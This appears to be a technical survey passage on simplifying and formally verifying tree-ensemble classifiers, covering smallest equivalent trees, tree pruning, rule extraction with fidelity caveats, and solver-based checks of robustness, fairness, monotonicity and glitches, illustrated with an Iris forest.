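The number of trees is a poor predictor of diagram size. The 100 trees for threeOf9 reduce to a single test, while the 15 trees for twonorm produce 11 million nodes. Much of this difference comes from the number of boxes. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the features, the banknote forest has about 6 × 10⁸ boxes and the twonorm forest about 10²⁷. A person can inspect the smallest diagrams, but only a program can use the largest.

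Simplifying each tree for the current region made the search much faster. On the ring dataset, the basic search without simplification did not finish in 72 hours, but the search took 7.4 seconds with simplification, early stopping and a better order of trees.

Boosted trees are harder to compress because sums of decimal scores are rarely equal, so a diagram of totals has few identical parts to share. Replacing the totals with classes helps, but a boosted model with 540 nodes for the glass2 dataset still became a class diagram of about 313,000 nodes.

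### The smallest equivalent tree

Some applications need an ordinary decision tree rather than a diagram with shared nodes. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same predictions as a forest. The algorithm can minimize the depth, the number of leaves, or first the depth and then the number of leaves.

The algorithm works on regions, which are blocks of neighbouring boxes. If every box in a region has the same class, one leaf is enough. Otherwise, the algorithm considers each threshold as the first split. The depth for that split is one more than the larger of the depths needed on its two sides, and the algorithm keeps the split with the smallest depth. Different splits often lead to the same region, so the algorithm uses dynamic programming, storing the answer for each region and reusing it.

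A feature with *h* thresholds has (*h* + 1)(*h* + 2)/2 ranges of neighbouring intervals. Multiplying these counts across features gives 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 270 regions for the Iris forest and about 10³⁶ for a forest with 20 features and ten thresholds on each. Vidal and colleagues reduce the work with a binary search over each feature's thresholds. Raising the threshold enlarges the lower side, so the tree for that side can get deeper but not shallower, and the reverse is true of the upper side. This search works only for depth, so minimizing the number of leaves takes longer.

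For the Iris forest, one smallest tree has ten leaves:

- Petal width ≤ 0.75: Setosa.
- Petal width between 0.75 and 1.65:
  - Petal length ≤ 4.75: Versicolor.
  - Longer petal, short sepal: Versicolor if the sepal is narrow, otherwise Setosa.
  - Longer petal, long sepal: Versicolor if petal width ≤ 1.55, otherwise Virginica.
- Petal width > 1.65:
  - Petal length > 4.75: Virginica.
  - Shorter petal, short sepal: Versicolor if the sepal is narrow, otherwise Setosa.
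  - Shorter petal, long sepal: Virginica.

No equivalent tree has fewer leaves. The forest classifies the flowers (6.0, 2.5, 4.0, 0.5), (5.0, 3.0, 5.0, 1.6) and (5.0, 3.0, 4.0, 1.8) as Setosa. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, and the smallest box around any two of these flowers also contains a Virginica flower, so the three need different leaves. There are also four Versicolor flowers that need four leaves and three Virginica flowers that need three, for the same reason.

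The original three trees also have ten leaves in total, but the single tree is often larger than the forest it replaces. Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of 3 on six datasets, with each numeric feature reduced to ten levels. The forests had 51 leaves on average, while the equivalent single trees with the fewest leaves averaged 227. The number of leaves fell from 43 to 12 for a dataset of candidate pulsars, but rose from 61 to 890 for a breast cancer dataset, where finding the tree took 23 minutes.

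A faster version still guarantees an equivalent tree, but not the smallest one. It samples 1,000 boxes from a region and picks the split that best separates their classes. If all the sampled boxes have the same class, an integer-programming solver checks whether the whole region has that class, and the program creates a leaf only if it does. This version took 0.28 seconds on average and produced about 20% more leaves than the minimum.

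The exact method quickly runs out of memory as thresholds get finer. Murtovi tried a method that builds the smallest equivalent tree, and it finished on only six of his 19 forests. Vidal and colleagues also tried deleting the parts of their trees that no training example reaches, which reduced the average to 33 leaves but did not preserve equivalence.

### Removing whole trees

Another approach keeps the ensemble but removes some trees and reweights the rest. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel et al., 2024) does this with a method called FIPE, which alternates between two steps. The first finds new weights, as many of them zero as possible, that give the same class as the original ensemble on a finite list of inputs. The second uses mixed-integer programming to search all possible inputs for one on which the two ensembles disagree. If the search finds any, FIPE adds them to the list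 and repeats the first step. This must end because the original ensemble has only finitely many boxes.

Minimizing the number of trees exactly is slow, so a faster version uses linear programming to minimize the sum of the weights instead. In tests on 11 datasets with ensembles of 50 trees, the faster version found ensembles as small as the exact method's on ten datasets and kept one extra tree on the other.

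The tests used AdaBoost, a boosting method in which each tree casts a weighted vote. The faster version kept an average of 79 trees from ensembles of 1,000, though the slowest case took about seven and a half hours. Earlier pruning methods, which do not guarantee equivalence, agreed with the original ensemble on at most 86% of test inputs when they kept the same number of trees.

Ensembles trained on a dataset with 12 yes-or-no features never needed more than 13 trees to make the same predictions, and those trained on a dataset with 17 never needed more than 18, however large the original ensemble was. We would expect this if each tree tests a single feature, as scikit-learn's AdaBoost trees do by default. Such trees add up to one score per feature plus a constant, so most trees in a large ensemble are redundant.

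FIPE preserves the predicted class but not the totals, so any probabilities calculated from them may change. The predicted class may also change where the original vote is tied, because FIPE searches only inputs on which the original class is strictly ahead. Suppose T1, T2 and T3 of the Iris forest receive the weights 2, 3 and 2. Any two trees still outvote the third, so the search finds no disagreement. But on the tied flower with measurements 5.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 1.8, T2 outweighs each of the others, and the prediction changes from Setosa to Versicolor. Ties are rare with AdaBoost's decimal weights but common under a majority vote, where an exact check must include the tie-break.

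### Why exact simplification is hard

Comparing two single trees is easy. It only requires checking whether any leaf's box in one tree overlaps the box of a leaf with a different output in the other. For two trees with 32,000 leaves each, this takes at most about a billion checks.

Checking whether two forests are equivalent is much harder. For any OR of ANDs, the forest described earlier votes "true" exactly when the formula is true, so it is equivalent to a single "true" leaf exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Deciding whether an OR of ANDs is true under every assignment is coNP-complete. Vidal and colleagues show that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard.

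Minimization can be hard even when comparison is easy. Zantema and Bodlaender proved in 2000 that finding a smallest tree equivalent to a given single tree is NP-hard. Finding the smallest tree equivalent to a forest is also NP-hard, as is removing as many trees as possible under FIPE's definition. For arbitrary propositional formulas, deciding whether an equivalent formula of a given size exists is believed to be harder still. Pagliarini and colleagues note that it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems of deciding whether some choice (here a short formula) works for every input.

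These results concern the worst case, and the experiments show that many real models are manageable. But sometimes the answer itself is too large to write down. For example, the earlier formula (*x*₁ ∧ *y*₁) ∨ … ∨ (*x*₂₀ ∧ *y*₂₀) fits in a small forest but not in a small tree. A decision diagram for it needs only 40 tests if each *x* comes just before its *y*, but about two million if all the *x*'s come first. For some other short formulas, the diagram is exponentially large in every variable order.

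## Shorter rule sets that only approximate the forest

Exact simplification often leaves a model too large to read. The class diagram of the banknote forest still has 46,417 nodes. Reducing a forest to a dozen rules usually requires changing some of its predictions. The usual measure of this loss is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the shorter model agrees with the original.

### How OptExplain shortens a forest

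OptExplain, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from the full set of decision rules, which is equivalent to the forest, and shortens it in five steps.

| Step | Setting | Effect | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter conditions | θ | drops conditions whose split has an information gain below θ | lost |
| Merge conditions | none | leaves one condition per feature in each rule | kept |
| Filter rules | φ | drops rules with a quality below φ | lost |
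| Group rules | ψ | rounds the class proportions and groups rules with equal results | lost |
| Limit the size | *k* | keeps the *k* heaviest rules in each group | lost |

Information gain measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the class. Dropping a condition makes a rule apply to more inputs, so an input can satisfy several rules of the same tree, as with the earlier shortened rule for T1. The filter can also remove conditions near the root and keep those near the leaves. For example, a split of ten cases into two pure groups of five gains one bit, while the first split on a difficult dataset may gain far less.

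The quality of a rule is (1 − *H*/log₂ *m*) × *Acc*, where *H* is the entropy of the classes at the leaf, *m* is the number of classes, and *Acc* is the tree's accuracy on the training examples left out of its random sample. The first factor is 1 for a pure leaf and 0 for an even mixture. It is about 0.22 for the leaf of T1 with 4 Setosa, 8 Versicolor and 1 Virginica, so a threshold of φ = 0.55 would remove that rule however accurate the tree is.

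The grouping step computes a rule's class signature by dividing each class's proportion by ψ and rounding up. With ψ = 0.5, the same leaf has the signature (1, 2, 1), so its single Virginica flower counts as much as its four Setosa flowers. Within each group, OptExplain keeps the *k* rules whose leaves hold the most training cases, and weights each rule by the number of cases in its leaf. To classify an input, the summary multiplies the signature of every satisfied rule by the rule's weight, adds up the results and picks the class with the largest total.

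A particle swarm chooses the four settings. It moves 20 candidate settings around for 20 rounds, drawing each towards the best ones found so far. The score to maximize is

ε × fidelity + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(5(*L*/(*mn*) − 1))),

where *L* is the number of conditions in the summary, *n* is the number of features and ε sets the importance of fidelity. The second fraction shrinks quickly once *L* exceeds *mn*. With ε = 0.9, brevity can make up for a loss of at most 11 percentage points of fidelity. The swarm is a heuristic, so the "optimal" explanation in the paper's title is only the best one it found.

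### Six rules for a diabetes forest

Zhang and colleagues trained 100 trees of unlimited depth on 668 patients and kept 100 patients for testing. OptExplain reduced the forest's 11,106 rules, with their 102,584 conditions, to six rules with one condition each:

| Condition | Vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes pedigree (a family-history score) ≤ 0.7 | negative | 30 |
| glucose ≤ 130 | negative | 23 |
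| glucose ≤ 157.5 | negative | 21 |
| body mass index > 28.7 | positive | 30 |
| age > 27.5 | positive | 22 |
| glucose > 122.5 | positive | 20 |

These rules are short, but they have to be read together. A patient with pedigree 0.5, glucose 125, body mass index 35 and age 40 satisfies all six, and "negative" wins by 74 to 72. Adding up the weights for every combination gives the summary's actual decisions:

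| Glucose | Pedigree ≤ 0.7 | Pedigree > 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 122.5 | negative | positive if body mass index > 28.7 and age > 27.5 |
| 122.5 to 130 | negative | positive if body mass index > 28.7 |
| 130 to 157.5 | positive if body mass index > 28.7 and age > 27.5 | positive if body mass index > 28.7 or age > 27.5 |
| over 157.5 | positive if body mass index > 28.7 or age > 27.5 | positive |

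The summary agreed with the forest on 92 of the 100 test patients. Both were 80% accurate, so each was right on four of the eight patients they disagreed about. With 100 cases, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. That rate is probably also too high, because the swarm's score uses fidelity on these same patients. Over ten random splits of the data, with trees limited to a depth of 10, fidelity averaged 88.3%.

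### Comparison with other extractors

Zhang and colleagues compare OptExplain with defragTrees, Hara and Hayashi's method, which uses Bayesian model selection to divide the inputs into a few regions, each with its own class probabilities. The journal version also compares it with inTrees, which prunes the forest's branches and puts a selection of them in an ordered list. Each table cell gives the average fidelity, with the average number of conditions in brackets.

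| Dataset | OptExplain, ε = 0.9 | OptExplain, ε = 0.5 | defragTrees | inTrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 88.4% (43.2) | 87.0% (37.2) | 81.9% (65.5) | 80.7% (23.4) |
| credit | 94.6% (9.8) | 94.2% (2.8) | 85% (8.7) | 76% (24) |
| diabetes | 88.3% (8.3) | 85.8% (4) | 74.8% (14.2) | 72.3% (152) |
| german | 88.7% (50.2) | 87.3% (19) | 69.8% (5.4) | 70.2% (14.2) |
| spambase | 92.9% (40.6) | 91.6% (22) | 91.7% (82) | 82.7% (51.3) |

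With ε = 0.9, OptExplain had the highest fidelity on all five datasets, though on the german credit data it needed nine times as many conditions as defragTrees. It was also faster than defragTrees on three datasets. On adult, it took 32 minutes and defragTrees took 97. But the comparison favours OptExplain because the swarm tunes its settings for fidelity on the test cases. The inTrees results are especially hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues ran that tool in R with its own default settings.

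Later studies support the low ranking of defragTrees but not that of inTrees. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) compared four extractors on 23 datasets. For random forests, defragTrees averaged 3.2 rules and 76% fidelity, while inTrees averaged 14.9 rules and 88% fidelity. Obregon's method, RCProb, averaged 20.0 rules and 92%, and its predecessor, RuleCOSI+, averaged 35.8 rules and 91%. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods, but not OptExplain or defragTrees. On 39 classification datasets, inTrees agreed best with the forest on average, followed by two methods that train a single tree on the forest's predictions.

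RCProb addresses another problem, overconfident rules. In RuleCOSI+, 73% of the rules extracted from random forests gave their class a probability of exactly 1, often based on a few training cases. A rule from a boosted model also gave probability 1 to the success of a wart treatment, but it was right for only six of seven new patients. RCProb adjusts these probabilities for small samples and gave that rule a probability of 0.956. OptExplain's signatures have a similar weakness. The signature of "pedigree ≤ 0.7" gives no weight to the positive class because the original leaf held only negative patients, even though the shortened rule covers many more patients than that leaf did.

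Some extractors do not aim for fidelity to the forest. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects and shortens rules, keeping at most 25, and evaluates them by how well they predict outcomes on new data. Its advantage over RuleFit and FIRE, which only select rules, grew with the depth of the trees.

### What fidelity shows

A summary can have high fidelity without capturing how the forest works. Two unrelated models that are each right on 95% of cases must agree on at least 90%. Obregon's comparison includes an ordinary decision tree trained on the same data without access to the ensemble. The tree's fidelity did not differ significantly from RCProb's for either random forests or boosted trees. An extractor's fidelity therefore means little without such a baseline to compare it with.

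A summary can also make the same predictions as the forest while using different features. Mairhöfer and colleagues measured how closely each summary matched the forest in both its predictions and the features it used. In a simulation where the class depended on a combination of two features, RuleFit reproduced the forest's predictions best but matched its use of features poorly. In their regression tests, the forest's most typical tree, used as the summary, relied on similar features to the forest but often gave different predictions.

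Fidelity also depends on which inputs the test set contains. Suppose T3 alone serves as a summary of the majority-vote Iris forest. It agrees with the forest on 147 of the 150 flowers in the dataset, a fidelity of 98%, but in only 26 of the 32 boxes. Most of the disagreement is in boxes with few or no flowers.

### Class profiles and maximum satisfiable cores

Zhang and colleagues also describe each class by a single rule, which they call its profile. Their method, ProClass, first runs the same filters but with a score that favours many conditions and one group of rules per class. It then gives each condition the weight of its rule and uses a MaxSAT solver to find the compatible set of conditions with the largest total weight. Merging these conditions leaves one interval per feature.

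For the diabetes forest, the negative profile includes a glucose level between 90 and 91.5, a body mass index between 25.9 and 26, and between 2 and 2.5 pregnancies. The positive profile includes a glucose level between 173.5 and 175 and an age between 33 and 33.5. Each range excludes its lower limit, so no whole number of pregnancies fits the negative profile and no age in whole years fits the positive one.

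The intervals are narrow because the solver maximizes the total weight of conditions that can hold together. It therefore includes every compatible condition, even one that shrinks the region, and the result is a single box in the grid formed by the group's thresholds. In the Iris forest, all the conditions in the Setosa rules are compatible, so without filtering the Setosa profile is a short, wide sepal and a petal width of at most 0.75. This covers only two of the 11 boxes that the forest classifies as Setosa. It leaves out the first example flower, which has a long sepal but still gets two of the three votes.

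A profile can also combine conditions from different rules without fully satisfying any of them. ProClass does not check that the forest predicts the class everywhere in the box, so that check requires a separate solver call.

The earlier tool Silas used whole branches instead of separate conditions. For a given class, Bride and colleagues take all branches that predict it and find the largest set that one input can satisfy, accounting for the branches' weights. They call this set the maximum satisfiable core. Two branches of the same tree exclude each other, so the core contains at most one branch per tree and describes where the trees agree most strongly. Bride and colleagues acknowledge that it covers "a very small set of input values". To broaden it, they randomly sample conditions, branches and trees before running the solver. According to Zhang and colleagues, different sampling settings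 could produce vastly different explanations, and the default settings often gave explanations that diverged from the model. They developed OptExplain's automatic tuning for this reason.

Profiles may be more useful as pictures. For a forest trained on images of handwritten digits, ProClass gives a brightness range for each important pixel, and these ranges form recognizable digits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the blurred profiles of 4, 5, 6 and 9 reveal possible weaknesses of the model. They report no test of this, and because each profile shows only one small region, the blur could also come from the extraction.

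### A systematic search for minimal rules

The methods so far rely on statistical filters, but Pagliarini and colleagues define exactly what a short rule should achieve and ask how hard it is to find. Their strong rule, the kind of formula described earlier, is true for a training example exactly when the forest predicts the class. A weak rule only has to meet one of two conditions on the training examples: the forest predicts the class whenever the rule is true, or the rule is true whenever the forest predicts the class.

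A short formula that guarantees the class is the easiest to find. It can be a single AND of conditions no longer than the forest, so the problem is in NP. The shortest strong rule may be exponentially long, and the paper's method of finding it by guessing a formula and checking it can take exponential time. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how the approach would compare with OptExplain in practice.

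Weak rules also have to hold only on the training data. But a weak rule that holds for every possible input can be used to prove things about the forest, which a high-fidelity summary cannot. For example, whenever the majority-vote Iris forest predicts Setosa, either the petal width is at most 0.75 or the sepal is short and wide. Anything proved about all flowers that meet this condition is therefore true of all flowers that the forest classifies as Setosa.

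### Searching for counterexamples with a summary

Zhang and colleagues consider complete verification of a forest impractical, so they propose using summaries to find its faults. Newer work such as *OC-space* searches the combinations of the trees' outputs directly. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the summary breaks a property, the forest probably does too. Fidelity alone does not justify this inference. A summary with 92% fidelity can disagree with the forest on every input in a region that holds 8% of the test cases, and safety properties often concern rare inputs.

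For example, suppose the property to verify for the Iris forest is that every flower with a sepal longer than 5.55 cm, a petal longer than 4.75 cm and a petal width above 1.55 cm is classified as Virginica. T3 violates this property at a petal width of 1.6 cm, where it outputs Versicolor. But T1 and T2 vote Virginica for all such flowers, so the forest satisfies the property. Any violation found in a summary must therefore be checked on the forest.

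Wang, Hou and colleagues, in *Tree Ensemble Property Verification from A Testing Perspective*, built this replay into a tool. It works in three stages:

1. Extract a summary with OptExplain's filters, tuned only for fidelity.
2. Look for compatible sets of its rules that together give a class the property forbids. Each set narrows down the region to search.
3. Generate up to 1,000 realistic inputs in that region and run the forest on them.

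In their diabetes example, the property required a positive prediction for patients within certain ranges, including glucose above 138.52. The summary had 24 rules, and the search narrowed the region to glucose above 157.5, body mass index between 27.9 and 28.9, and age up to 27.5. The tool found a 21-year-old patient in this region, with glucose 157.64, whom the forest classified as negative. In the summary, this patient satisfies three negative rules with a total weight of 351 and seven positive rules with a total weight of 295.

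Wang and colleagues then generated 100 random properties for each of three datasets. Within an hour per property, the tool found counterexamples to 75% of the properties for diabetes, 60% for a software-defect dataset and 58% for a particle-physics dataset. Every counterexample is genuine because the forest itself produced the forbidden output. But Wang and colleagues do not report how many violations failed on replay, so the experiment does not show how often a violation in the summary carries over to the forest. They also did not try random sampling without a summary. Many of the properties required one randomly chosen class throughout randomly chosen ranges, so they may have been easy to break even without the summary.

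Inputs on which the approximation and the original model disagree can be used to improve the approximation. *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) trains a decision tree or a neural network to approximate a model of any kind, then uses the SMT solver Z3 to search the approximation for violations. It runs the original model on each violating input. If the two predictions differ, it adds the input and the original model's prediction to the training data, and it retrains the approximation after collecting several such cases.

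Even if the solver finds no violation in the summary, the forest may still violate the property. For example, a solver can prove that T3 never outputs Versicolor when the petal width is above 1.65. But T1 and T2 outvote T3 and classify a flower in the Iris data with measurements 4.9, 2.5, 4.5 and 1.7 as Versicolor.

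## Verifying a property for every possible input

Proving that a forest has no faults requires the formula of the whole ensemble, not a shorter rule set. A solver searches this formula for a violation, as in the earlier Iris examples. The hard parts are stating the property exactly and, for a large ensemble, finishing the search.

### From a requirement to a solver query

Verification takes five steps:

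1. Choose the domain, meaning the range of inputs that the claim covers.
2. Write the property as a formula, usually of the form "if the input meets condition *A*, then the output meets condition *B*".
3. Negate the property. The negation of "if *A* then *B*" is "*A* and not *B*", so the condition on the input stays as it is.
4. Join the negated property, the domain and the model's formula with ANDs.
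5. Run the solver. "Unsatisfiable" proves the property for the whole domain. A solution is a counterexample, which one then runs on the real model. "Unknown" leaves the question open.

Sato and colleagues build this query, *M* ∧ ¬φ ∧ ρ, where *M* is the model's formula, φ the property and ρ the domain.

Kumar illustrates the steps with two small trees that together predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The model predicts sliding when the trees' outputs add up to a positive number. The property to verify is that the model never predicts sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m.

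- The first tree tests groundwater depth and then the strength of shaking. For depths of 2.5 m or more, it outputs −0.1 if the shaking is below 0.42 g (*g* being the acceleration of gravity) and 0.05 otherwise.
- The second tree outputs 0.2 if the site is less than 1 km from a free face, such as a riverbank, and −0.3 otherwise.

A site satisfies the query if its groundwater is deeper than 5 m and its total is positive. Kumar's counterexample has groundwater at 5.5 m, a distance of 0.5 km from a free face and shaking of 0.45 g, so its total is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. With weaker shaking, the total is still positive, at −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. The model therefore breaks the rule at every site within 1 km of a free face where groundwater is deeper than 5 m.

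A property can also hold because no input meets its condition. If a typo turns the condition into "petal width ≤ 0.75 and petal width > 1.65", for example, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" whatever the model predicts. Running the solver on only the domain and the condition exposes the error, because that query should have a solution.

Four properties come up often. In the table, *f* is the model's score and κ its predicted class.

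| Property | What the solver searches for |
|---|---|
| Output range from α to β | an input *x* with *f*(*x*) < α or *f*(*x*) > β |
| Robustness at *v* with radius ε | an input *x* with every *x*ᵢ within ε of *v*ᵢ, and κ(*x*) ≠ κ(*v*) |
| Individual fairness | inputs *x* and *y* with *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for every unprotected feature *i*, and κ(*x*) ≠ κ(*y*) |
| Monotonicity in feature *j* | inputs *x* and *y* with *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for every other feature *i*, *x*ⱼ ≤ *y*ⱼ, and *f*(*x*) > *f*(*y*) |

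### Robustness around one input

A prediction is robust if small changes to the input do not alter it. The majority-vote Iris forest classifies the flower with measurements 6.0, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2 as Setosa, and this prediction is safe as long as no measurement changes by more than 0.55 cm. Petal width then stays at or below 0.75, which guarantees Setosa, as shown earlier. Just beyond that radius, petal width can reach 0.76. T2 and T3 then switch to Versicolor, which T1 already outputs, and Setosa loses by three votes to none. (If the trees tested "<" instead of "≤", a change of exactly 0.55 would already be enough.)

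The largest safe radius must be the distance from one of the flower's measurements to a threshold, because the prediction can change only where a measurement reaches a threshold. For this flower, the distances are 0.45, 0.55, 0.75, 1.35, 1.45 and 3.35. At 0.45, the sepal can become short, but this only moves T1's vote to Setosa. A binary search over the six distances finds the answer in at most three solver calls.

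The result depends on how distance is measured. The radius above limits the change in each feature separately, while Hamming distance counts the changed features, however large the changes are. Under Hamming distance, a single change is enough to alter the flower's prediction, since changing petal width alone can do it. Izza and colleagues encode Hamming distance, which also suits categorical features. Over their 31 majority-vote forests of 100 trees, the average time to check one input ranged from 0.05 to 2.7 seconds.

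Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define robustness over every input in the domain. No classifier with numeric features and more than one output can satisfy this definition literally, because some nearly identical inputs fall on opposite sides of a boundary between classes. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that admits students above a cut-off grade. Two applicants whose grades are just above and just below the cut-off must get different answers. Robustness is therefore a sensible requirement only around chosen inputs, or in regions where the right answer is clear.

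A violation may not be a fault, even when the check is limited to regions around chosen inputs. Chandra and colleagues checked a published classifier near each of 2,200 test inputs and found 258 violations. In 35 cases, the nearby training data contained both classes, so we would expect a boundary there. In 137 cases, all the nearby training examples had the same class, so the change of prediction is suspicious. The other 86 had too few nearby examples to tell.

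### Fairness and monotonicity

A model is individually fair if changing only a person's protected features, such as race or gender, never changes the prediction. The property compares two people, so the query uses two copies of the model's formula. With two classes, the query requires the first copy to output one class and the second copy the other. With more classes, Izza and colleagues require one class to beat every other class in the first copy, and at least one other class to beat it in the second.

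The Iris forest illustrates this if we treat sepal width as protected. The flowers (5.0, 2.5, 4.0, 1.8) and (5.0, 3.0, 4.0, 1.8) differ only in sepal width, but the majority-vote forest classifies the first as Versicolor and the second as Setosa. With a weighted vote, the forest classifies both as Versicolor, and changing sepal width alone never changes its prediction. T1 still tests sepal width, so a model can pass the check even though it uses a protected feature.

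Izza and colleagues verified majority-vote forests of 100 trees on four datasets common in fairness research: Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit (credit risk) and Ricci (firefighter promotions).

| Dataset | Protected features | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | race, gender | 6 | 78.4% | 0.13 | unfair |
| COMPAS | race, gender | 5 | 58.8% | 0.07 | unfair |
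| German Credit | age, gender | 3 | 70.0% | 0.42 | fair |
| Ricci | race | 3 | 100% | 0.05 | unfair |

The checks were fast. A result of "unfair" means only that at least one pair of inputs breaks the rule, not that many people are affected. The Ricci forest failed despite perfect test accuracy. This may be because the random choice of features at each split makes some trees test race even when it doesn't improve the prediction, and those trees can decide a close vote.

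The German Credit result may be trivial. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so a forest that approves everyone would also be 70% accurate, and it would treat everyone alike. The definition also keeps all unprotected features fixed, so a model can satisfy it while discriminating by postcode where postcode reveals race.

Checking monotonicity also uses two copies, but the inputs differ in one feature, and it matters which input has the higher value. For example, a bank may require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. Searching for a drop across a single threshold is enough, because the score is constant between thresholds and a drop across several thresholds must include a drop across at least one of them.

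### Glitches

Many relationships are not monotonic, so a monotonicity check does not suit them, and a robustness check flags every ordinary decision boundary. Chandra and colleagues therefore look for a narrower fault they call a glitch, in which the output changes and then changes back as one feature rises. In their admissions example, the model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

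Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs *x*⁻, *x* and *x*⁺ that differ in only one feature, with *x* in the middle. The output at *x* is either higher than at both outer inputs or lower than at both. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance between *x*⁻ and *x*⁺, so a narrow, deep dip scores highest.

The majority-vote Iris forest contains a glitch. For a flower with sepal length 5.0 cm, sepal width 3.0 cm and petal length 4.0 cm, the forest predicts Setosa up to a petal width of 0.75 cm, Versicolor up to 1.65 cm, and Setosa again above that, where the vote is tied. If Setosa counts as 1 and the other classes as 0, both jumps are 1 and the outer inputs are just over 0.9 cm apart, so the glitch's magnitude is about 1.1 per centimetre. The weighted forest does not return to Setosa and has no such glitch.

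A glitch requires two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of *x*. These can come from two different trees or from a single tree that tests the feature twice, although Chandra and colleagues state that they must come from different trees. They prove that deciding whether an ensemble contains a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4.

The tool Vikriti looks for glitches using three copies of the model and mixed-integer programming. It found them in all 15 models tested, although the minimum magnitude for a glitch was only 0.001, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. At that threshold, even a slow swing across a feature's whole range counts if the class changes and then changes back.

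The most convincing case is an XGBoost model that predicts whether a breast mass is malignant. One feature measures concave points in cell outlines, and a higher value usually indicates malignancy. For one combination of values of the other 31 features, a slight rise in this measure switched the prediction from malignant to benign, and a further slight rise switched it back. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

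It is less clear how well glitches identify faults in general. Around sampled test inputs for ten models, Chandra and colleagues counted 5,440 robustness violations and 177 glitches. The training data explained 4,335 of the robustness violations, so searching for glitches avoids many false alarms. It can also miss many faults, since one model had no glitches but 333 robustness violations that contradicted the nearby training data.

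### How the verifiers search

To check any of these properties, a verifier searches for a combination of paths that gives a forbidden output, but it can avoid trying every combination. Suppose the property is that, in the boosted Iris model, Virginica's score never exceeds Versicolor's by more than 1.1. The quickest check ignores the split conditions and adds up the most extreme leaves. Virginica's highest total is 0.72452 and Versicolor's lowest is −0.40355, so Virginica's lead is at most 1.12807. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property.

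The bound is loose because Versicolor's lowest total requires a petal length below 3, while Virginica's highest requires at least 4.75. Splitting the inputs at petal length 3 separates these cases. Below 3, Virginica's lead is at most −0.0129. At 3 or above, Versicolor's total is at least −0.30277, so the lead is at most 1.02729. Both bounds are under 1.1, so one split is enough to prove the property.

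Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool VoTE starts with conservative bounds of this kind. If these are inconclusive, it enumerates the feasible path combinations. It takes a branch of one tree, keeps only the branches of the next tree that overlap with it, and continues through the ensemble. This enumeration makes VoTE complete. Changing the order in which it visits child nodes made it 4% to 91% faster on trees with a depth of 10 or more. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe it as practical for up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20 on data with few features. It scales poorly to data with many features, because branches that test different features do not exclude each other, which leaves many more combinations to check.

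Kumar credits Chen and colleagues with a 2019 method for verifying robustness that is faster than mixed-integer programming. The method builds a graph with one node for each leaf and connects two leaves of different trees if some input reaches both. With numeric features, a path combination is feasible exactly when all its leaves are connected to one another, forming a clique. The highest possible output is the greatest total weight of any such clique.

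Searching the whole graph takes too long, so the method divides the trees into small groups, finds the best clique in each group and adds up the results to get a sound upper bound. Larger groups tighten the bound but take more time, and the bound is exact only when all the trees are merged.

Veritas, a later tool by Devos and colleagues, searches the same graph one leaf at a time. It scores each partial combination of leaves optimistically, by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the best value still reachable in each remaining tree. It then extends the combination with the highest score, which is an upper bound on the ensemble's maximum output. The score of any finished combination is a lower bound. The search can stop as soon as either bound proves or disproves the property, and both bounds remain valid if it runs out of time or memory.

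| Method | Complete? | Where it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| SMT | yes | many trees and thresholds, or several copies of the model |
| Mixed-integer programming | yes, apart from rounding in the solver | many trees, though later than SMT in the glitch tests |
| Clique bounds | only if it merges all the trees | large groups of trees with overlapping leaves |
| VoTE | yes | many features |
| Veritas | yes, if time and memory suffice | many partial combinations with similar scores |

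SMT is the most flexible because it accepts almost any property expressible in arithmetic, but in Chandra and colleagues' tests it was far slower than mixed-integer programming. On one of the smaller models, the SMT solver Z3 averaged 29 seconds per feature, while the mixed-integer solver Gurobi averaged 0.2 seconds. On a model with 22 features, Gurobi averaged 29 seconds per feature, and Z3 finished none within its limit of 5,000 seconds. However, mixed-integer solvers usually work with rounded numbers and accept tiny violations of constraints, so a "no solution" result from one is a weaker guarantee than the same result from an exact solver.

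The difficulty of verification depends as much on the property as on the method. Checking robustness around one input is much easier than searching the whole domain, because nearby inputs can't reach most leaves. Within 0.55 cm of the example flower, T1 has two reachable leaves and T2 and T3 have one each, so there are two path combinations to check instead of the forest's 17 feasible ones.

### Checking each tree alone

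Silas avoids combinations altogether. Its Model Audit module checks the trees one at a time and accepts the ensemble if every tree passes. For a property that concerns a single input and a model with two classes, this is sound:

- If the property allows both classes for an input, the ensemble cannot break it there.
- If it allows only one class, every tree that passes must output that class. Each tree then gives the class a probability above one half, so the average is above one half and the ensemble outputs it as well.
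- If it allows neither class, no tree can pass.

Ties do not affect the argument if the trees and the ensemble break them in the same way. The used-car model in Silas's case study has only two classes, "good buy" and "bad buy", so checking each tree separately can prove that the model never classifies the recalled car as a "good buy".

The per-tree shortcut is incomplete because an ensemble can satisfy a property that some of its trees violate. Suppose the Iris forest only has to distinguish Setosa from other species. Its majority vote classifies every flower with petal width at most 0.75 as Setosa, but T1 alone does not, as the example flower shows. The shortcut can therefore reject many safe models.

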